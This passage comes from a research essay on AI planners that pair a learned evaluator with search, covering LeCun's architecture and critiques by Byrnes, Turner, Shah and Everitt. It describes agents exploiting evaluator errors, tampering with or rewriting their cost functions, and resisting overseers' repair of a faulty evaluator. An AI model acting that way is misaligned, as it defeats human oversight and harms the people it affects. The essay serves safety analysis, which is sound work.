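where $N(s, a)$ is the number of times the search visited move $a$. If 800 visits split into 600, 150 and 50, the policy learns to give the three moves 75%, 19% and 6%. It keeps the search's preferences but not the replies, positions and values behind them. The result can be strong. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela's policy alone rates above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

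The policy that imitates the search also makes its own mistakes. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of the same network would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong, usually because the last layers replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. When they ran the search used in training on these positions, the right move received 93% of the visits on average. An overseer who checked only the search would have missed the policy's mistakes.

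In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's evaluator rated the position after the right move above the position after the policy's move. Comparing the two with this evaluator would nearly always have exposed the error, which supports keeping the comparison at run time. With enough search, the full program finds the right moves.

The study also shows that people can change a policy without retraining it. Sandmann and colleagues recovered 72% of the 8,648 puzzles by shifting the values in one layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129. Editing an evaluator can also have side effects, but its new scores are at least easy to list.

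### What a direct comparison would measure

The evidence shows that separation gives overseers more access, but not that they catch more harmful behaviour as a result. No study here gives them both kinds of system and compares how well they do.

Such a study could start from one evaluator with a known, planted fault, such as giving high scores to long answers that avoid the question. The researchers would build three systems from it, with the same data and total computation: one that searches with the evaluator at run time, a policy trained to score well on the evaluator, and a policy trained to imitate the search. Auditors who don't know the fault would have a fixed time to examine one of the systems. Christian and colleagues ran a small version of one part of this when they planted the authority words in a language model and tested which measure found them.

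The main result would be the share of faults that auditors find before the system does damage, along with their false alarms. The study should record how long a repair takes, what it breaks, and whether it still holds when the search gets ten times the budget. If auditors found 60% of the faults in one kind of system and 40% in another, showing the difference reliably would take about 95 independent audits of each. Some of the faults should involve plans that look harmless at every step, because a list of scores is least likely to help with those. The auditors of the policies should have access to the evaluator used in training, as real developers would, because otherwise the study would mostly measure the effect of hiding it.

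## Arguments about much more capable planners

In every test so far, the planner chose among routes, arm movements, moves in a game or written answers. A planner that could design machines, run a company or persuade people would have far more options, including many that nobody has thought of. Researchers haven't tested such a system, so they argue from its design, and they disagree about whether combining a learned evaluator with a powerful search would keep advanced AI under control.

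### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a position paper, without experiments, that proposes a design for an agent that would learn about the world much as animals do. The agent plans using a form of model-predictive control. A perception module estimates the current state, an actor proposes actions, a learned world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

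The cost module has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, which measures how bad a state is at that moment. It also has a trained part, the critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost still to come. LeCun writes the cost of a state $s$ as

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s),$$

where the $IC_i$ are the fixed terms and the $TC_j$ the trained ones. A further module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the task. LeCun's examples of fixed terms include a low battery, overheating, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and discomfort at human pain.

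To train the critic, the agent stores each state together with its intrinsic cost. The critic then learns to predict later costs from earlier states, in the simplest case by minimising

$$\left(IC(s_{t+\delta}) - TC(s_t)\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the delay. A robot that has often run out of power far from a charger would learn to give a high cost to being far away with a low battery.

LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost would make the agent controllable. Designers would write down an objective instead of programming every behaviour, which he considers simpler and more robust because the agent can adapt when conditions change. He insists that neither learning nor outside interference may alter this cost, so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints"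 among the things the cost would measure. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who criticises the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), says LeCun has also promoted it as a path to AI that is "controllable and steerable".

In 2026, AMI Labs, the company that LeCun chairs, similarly promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun thinks an intelligent machine needs one component to check whether a proposed output is good and another to search for the best one. He expects people to remain in charge of such systems, much as an advisor directs a PhD student.

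### What a fixed cost and a guardrail guarantee

Even if the terms of the intrinsic cost are fixed, the configurator can change the agent's priorities by changing the weights on those terms. Suppose one plan finishes a task but hurts someone, for a cost of 4 on the human pain term. Another plan hurts nobody but leaves the task unfinished, for a cost of 3 on the task term. With both weights at 1, the agent picks the harmless plan. If the configurator halves the weight on pain, the harmful plan's cost falls to 2, and the agent picks it instead. An overseer would therefore have to check the configurator as well as the fixed terms.

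LeCun's agent also has a faster mode, in which a trained policy chooses actions directly, without using the world model or the cost module. The policy learns to imitate the results of planning, as AlphaZero's does. In this mode, a guardrail inside the cost module would not stop a bad action.

A guardrail can be a hard constraint or a penalty that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Meta AI describes violations as part of the intrinsic cost, which makes its guardrails penalties. AMI Labs' phrase "subject to" suggests hard constraints, but the company does not explain how they would work.

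A hard constraint still depends on detecting violations in the world model's predictions, and a detector that is adequate for a narrow search can be useless for a wide one. Suppose that 1% of possible plans do serious harm, that these plans also have the lowest costs because they take shortcuts, and that the detector misses one harmful plan in a thousand. A planner that compares 1,000 independent plans then has a 1% chance of choosing a harmful one. With 100,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with a million it is almost 100%.

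This result depends on harmful plans being better at the task than harmless ones. If they were no better, the planner would choose a harmful one about once in 100,000 decisions, however many plans it compared. A designer therefore needs to know both how often a guardrail fails and whether the harmful plans that get past it tend to score well.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would give a highly capable agent good motives. Some of the drives in LeCun's list could even work against human control. For example, an agent that has to keep its battery charged benefits from making sure that nobody can refuse to recharge it. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the way many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Byrnes argues that removing hunger,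 pain and curiosity from the list would not be enough, because a beneficial goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives the agent a reason to take these steps.

Whether the objection applies depends on which plans an agent can make. A warehouse robot that can only plan routes between shelves and chargers cannot take over its electricity supply, however much its cost function would favour doing so. The objection applies to agents that can predict how people will respond and plan around those responses.

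LeCun's social drives are supposed to make the agent kind, but he describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People would watch video from the robot's camera and answer five questions with scores from 1 to 10: is the robot interacting with humans, are nearby humans joyful, is the robot in human company, is someone praising it, and is anyone in pain? Developers would combine the answers into one score, train a network to predict it and freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost.

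An agent could score very well by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they praised it constantly. The network might answer all five questions correctly, and the fault would then be in the choice of questions.

Learning adds two more sources of error. The frozen network has to generalise from the labelled video to everything the agent later sees, and the critic has to generalise from past costs to plans unlike any the agent has tried. Byrnes points out that the agent's own search makes both problems harder. An agent that gets high scores from films of happy people might edit the films until some odd texture scores far higher than anything real. An agent that can invent new technology might settle on a strange plan because the critic greatly underestimates its cost.

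Experience can correct the critic but not the frozen network that computes the intrinsic cost. If a plan turns out to have a high intrinsic cost, the agent stores that cost and the critic learns from it, although this comes too late if the damage is irreversible. Because the critic learns to predict the network's output, even a perfect critic would reproduce the network's mistakes. Making the intrinsic cost immutable stops it from getting worse but also preserves any error it had at the start.

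A fixed intrinsic cost may also work poorly with a perception module that keeps learning, because it takes that module's description of the world as input. If further training changes how the module represents a person in pain, the old formula may no longer detect one.

Small experiments support part of this argument. In Singh's two-room task, for example, the critic was less accurate on predicted scenes than on real ones. The experiments don't show whether a capable agent would harm people. Byrnes's most vivid examples also depend on his own version of the social drives, as he acknowledges, and a better version might avoid them. He concludes that designing the cost is an unsolved problem, and he thinks researchers should solve it before they build the rest. He compares the project to creating a new intelligent species and leaving its attitude to humans as a detail for later.

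### Leventov's modified design

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023), a reply to Byrnes, proposes an extra module called the Altruism Controller. H-JEPA is the hierarchical world model in LeCun's design. The module would record how much social and self-interested terms usually contribute to the agent's choices in each kind of situation. Saving power may reasonably dominate when a robot plans how to open a cabinet, but human happiness should matter more when it plans a whole day. If self-interested terms had an unusually large influence on a plan, the module would make the agent reconsider or have the configurator adjust it.

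The module checks the balance between terms, so it could catch an agent that sacrifices people to keep its battery full. But it does not test whether any of the terms measures the right thing. It would miss the heroin plan, which would look highly altruistic because it scores extremely well on the social terms.

To guard against plans that exploit errors in the terms, Leventov suggests adding many components to the critic, each trained to judge whether a plan meets human standards in a field such as ethics, physics or psychology. A bad plan would then have to get past all of them. The earlier tests of ensembles suggest that this helps to the extent that the components make different mistakes. Byrnes commented on Leventov's post that he could not picture what code to write for these components, even if one person's opinion settled every disagreement about the standards.

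Leventov's proposal makes the design problem more specific but does not solve it. He accepts that the modified design would not be provably safe, but says the same of almost every other current approach. The Altruism Controller could fail, and the robot could tamper with it or even with the supposedly immutable cost.

### Turner's argument against maximising a grader

Byrnes treats robust evaluation as a hard technical problem. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that designers create much of the problem by building an agent to maximise an evaluator's output. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. The paper compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever the mother would rate as hard work.

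At first both children behave well. As the rating-driven child understands the mother better, he notices that her crush on the gym teacher makes her overrate any plan that involves being near the teacher. A superintelligent version of the child might discover a meaningless pattern of scribbles that would be rated ten million. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a pattern.

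Turner calls the rating-driven arrangement "grader optimisation". The term applies when a grader's output is the main or only thing the agent maximises. A person who thinks of five activities and chooses the one that sounds most fun is using a grader but is not a grader optimiser. Using a grader during training is also compatible with the argument if the trained agent pursues something other than high grades. The basic formula for a separate evaluator and optimiser fits the definition, since only the score affects the choice. Turner estimated a probability of about 95% that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent.

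#### Picking errors and constructing them

Turner and Baker describe a grader optimiser as actively searching for inputs that fool its grader. How well this describes a real system depends on how the system generates candidates. Best-of-n maximises a score, but only over the answers that a language model writes. If one answer in a trillion fools the reward model, a sample of a million answers has a one-in-a-million chance of including one.

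A proposer that can analyse the reward model might write that answer on its first attempt. KataGo's self-play missed the ring attack, but an adversary trained to beat KataGo found it with far less computation. The number of plans compared is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a search is. A short search guided by knowledge of the evaluator can find errors that a long random search would miss. Gradient search falls between the two, because it uses the evaluator's slope without analysing how the evaluator works.

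Turner and Baker suggest that grading fails against a superintelligent agent even for goals as simple as playing noughts and crosses. This holds only if the agent can act outside the game, where it might interfere with the camera or persuade the referee. If it can only place marks on a board, an evaluator that follows the rules exactly leaves it nothing to exploit.

### Values that steer the search

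In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner (2022) proposes an alternative, an agent whose values guide its search without being the search's target. Turner defines a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person who values sweets may reach for one on seeing it and may plan a trip to the shop when hungry. If one of these influences were removed, the person would still value sweets. By contrast, one bad error in a grader can determine which plan is chosen if the optimizer compares all possible plans.

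Turner also expects a thoughtful agent to protect itself from its own errors. An agent that values diamonds could predict that searching every conceivable plan would probably turn up one that looks good to it but produces few diamonds, so it would avoid that kind of search. A comment on Turner and Baker's essay similarly argues that an agent that can evaluate search methods as well as plans would reject a search through all plans, because it could foresee the result.

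A hand-written optimizer can't provide this protection, because it runs the same search regardless of what the search is likely to find. To gain the protection, designers would have to let the learned part decide which plans to consider and when to stop. Overseers would then lose the readable search procedure, which is one of the main reasons to separate search from the evaluator.

#### How many plans, and where they come from

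Turner gives a rough program for a diamond-valuing agent. It starts with an empty plan, and a generative model suggests five changes. The agent adopts the first change that raises the expected number of diamonds, then asks for more suggestions until none helps. The agent never considers more than five changes at once, but 1,000 rounds can involve 5,000 comparisons, and each one favours changes whose benefits the agent overestimates.

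The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this looks like an ordinary planner maximising a score. Turner answered that the two kinds of agent would have different generative models. Training would have taught the diamond-valuing agent to suggest ways of making diamonds, and a grader optimiser to suggest ways of influencing its grader. This is plausible, but it makes the agent's safety depend on what its generative model has learned.

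Shah had made a more general version of this objection. Considering only two or three plans does not by itself make an agent safer, because its safety also depends on where those plans came from. Suppose a proposer supplies three plans, each of which it chose from a million drafts using the same evaluator. Choosing the best of the three is then the same as choosing the best of three million drafts, with most of the search done before the final step.

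Shah also considered where safer plans might come from. The agent could stay close to plans that people have already tried, which would help in the medium term but would rule out the new ideas that people want from advanced AI. It could choose from a set of plans known to be safe, but someone would have to be able to specify that set. It could also generate plans from good values, but designers would have to instil those values correctly. For example, a child who is supposed to value hard work might learn to value difficult challenges instead, and keep taking harder courses as their grades fall.

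#### A conflict outside the agent

Byrnes added that Turner's design only hides the conflict. A programmer who wants diamonds may build an agent whose concept of a diamond is slightly different. The agent then has no internal grader to fool and sees itself as finding clever ways to make diamonds, but the programmer sees it exploiting a mistake in the concept. Turner and Byrnes later found that they disagreed less than they had thought, partly because Turner had not made clear that an agent could use a grader without being a grader optimiser.

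Shah's example shows why the range of options matters for this objection too. Suppose training has rewarded an agent for getting pretty, transparent stones, and the agent mistakenly values clear quartz as well as diamonds. The mistake makes no difference if the only stones on sale are diamonds. But if the agent can build factories, and a diamond costs 100 times as much to make as a piece of quartz, it will fill its warehouses with quartz. It doesn't have to look for a flaw in its values to do this, because making quartz is the cheapest way to satisfy them.

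Turner replies that agents with different tastes are not necessarily trying to exploit the difference. A child who prefers mocha to a parent's latte, for example, isn't searching for drinks the parent would dislike. The distinction is fair and may matter a great deal in practice, since an agent that tries to find errors will probably find more of them. But it doesn't remove the risk, because a difference in values can do serious harm even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

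A commenter on the same essay suggests that Turner's picture may describe only a young agent whose habits suit familiar situations. If the hard-working child had to study alone on a tropical island, the old habits would help little, and the child would do better to adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal and plan for it. The commenter expects very capable agents to turn all their values into explicit goals like this, which would bring back the problems of maximising a score. Another commenter replies that the agent's existing values would still control which goals it adopts. Neither commenter offers evidence about what trained agents do.

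### Fooling an evaluator and changing it

Turner's argument concerns plans that fool a grader. An agent might also alter the grader itself, and whether this would raise the agent's score depends on how it scores the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, distinguish agents that judge future events with their present evaluator from agents that predict what their future evaluator will say. If $V_{\text{now}}$ is the present evaluator, $V_{\text{later}}$ is the one in place after the plan and $s$ is the resulting state, these agents maximise

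$$V_{\text{now}}(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{later}}(s)$$

respectively. The following example compares three plans:

| Plan | Real diamonds | Score from the present evaluator | Score from the future evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamonds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Make fakes that fool the evaluator | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Rewrite the evaluator to give 1,000 points to everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

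An agent built to make diamonds will rewrite its evaluator if it chooses plans by predicting the score its future evaluator will give. If it scores predicted outcomes with its present evaluator instead, it gains nothing from the rewrite, because the resulting world has no diamonds and scores 0. But it still makes fake diamonds, because its present evaluator scores them as real. Using the present evaluator removes the incentive to corrupt it but doesn't correct its existing errors.

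A much more capable planner can also make the evaluator harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent will avoid changes to its evaluator that lead to worse results by its present standards, if it judges those changes with its present evaluator and understands that they would alter its later actions. This helps protect a good evaluator, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop its overseers from repairing a faulty one. A robot that can only plan routes across a field cannot prevent such repairs, so engineers can replace its costmap freely. A planner that can predict and influence its engineers might make replacing its evaluator much harder.

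LeCun's design combines elements of both kinds of agent. The actor scores predicted states with the current intrinsic cost, so it gains nothing directly from changing that cost. But the critic learns from a stored record of intrinsic costs. If the agent once tampered with the intrinsic cost module and the record then showed low costs, the critic would learn that tampering leads to low costs, and the actor would begin to favour it. The module therefore has to be physically out of the agent's reach as well as excluded from training.

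### What argument alone can settle

Some of these claims need no experiment. If an optimizer compares every possible plan, and a bad plan scores better than every good one, it will choose a bad plan. Likewise, choosing among three heavily selected plans involves as much selection as choosing among all the drafts behind them. A single example can also refute a claim that a design is safe with any evaluator, and the heroin plan does this for the version of the social drives that Byrnes reconstructs.

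The arguments can't establish how often such failures would happen. A tendency to choose overrated plans does not by itself imply bad results, because a wider search still finds better plans on average when the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed. Turner's argument and LeCun's case for control each depend on a premise that doesn't follow from the structure of the design. To predict a catastrophe, Turner's argument must also assume that the evaluator overrates some plans by a very large amount and that the planner can find them. LeCun's case assumes that designers can write costs and guardrails that still work when the planner finds plans they never imagined.

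Researchers could test both premises on a small scale by keeping one evaluator fixed in a simulated world where they can measure every plan's true value. They could then vary how many plans the optimizer compares, what kinds of action the plans can include, and how much information the proposer has about the evaluator. Most experiments so far have varied only the number of plans. By these arguments, the other two factors could matter more, because a capable planner would be able to act in new ways and might also understand its own evaluator.
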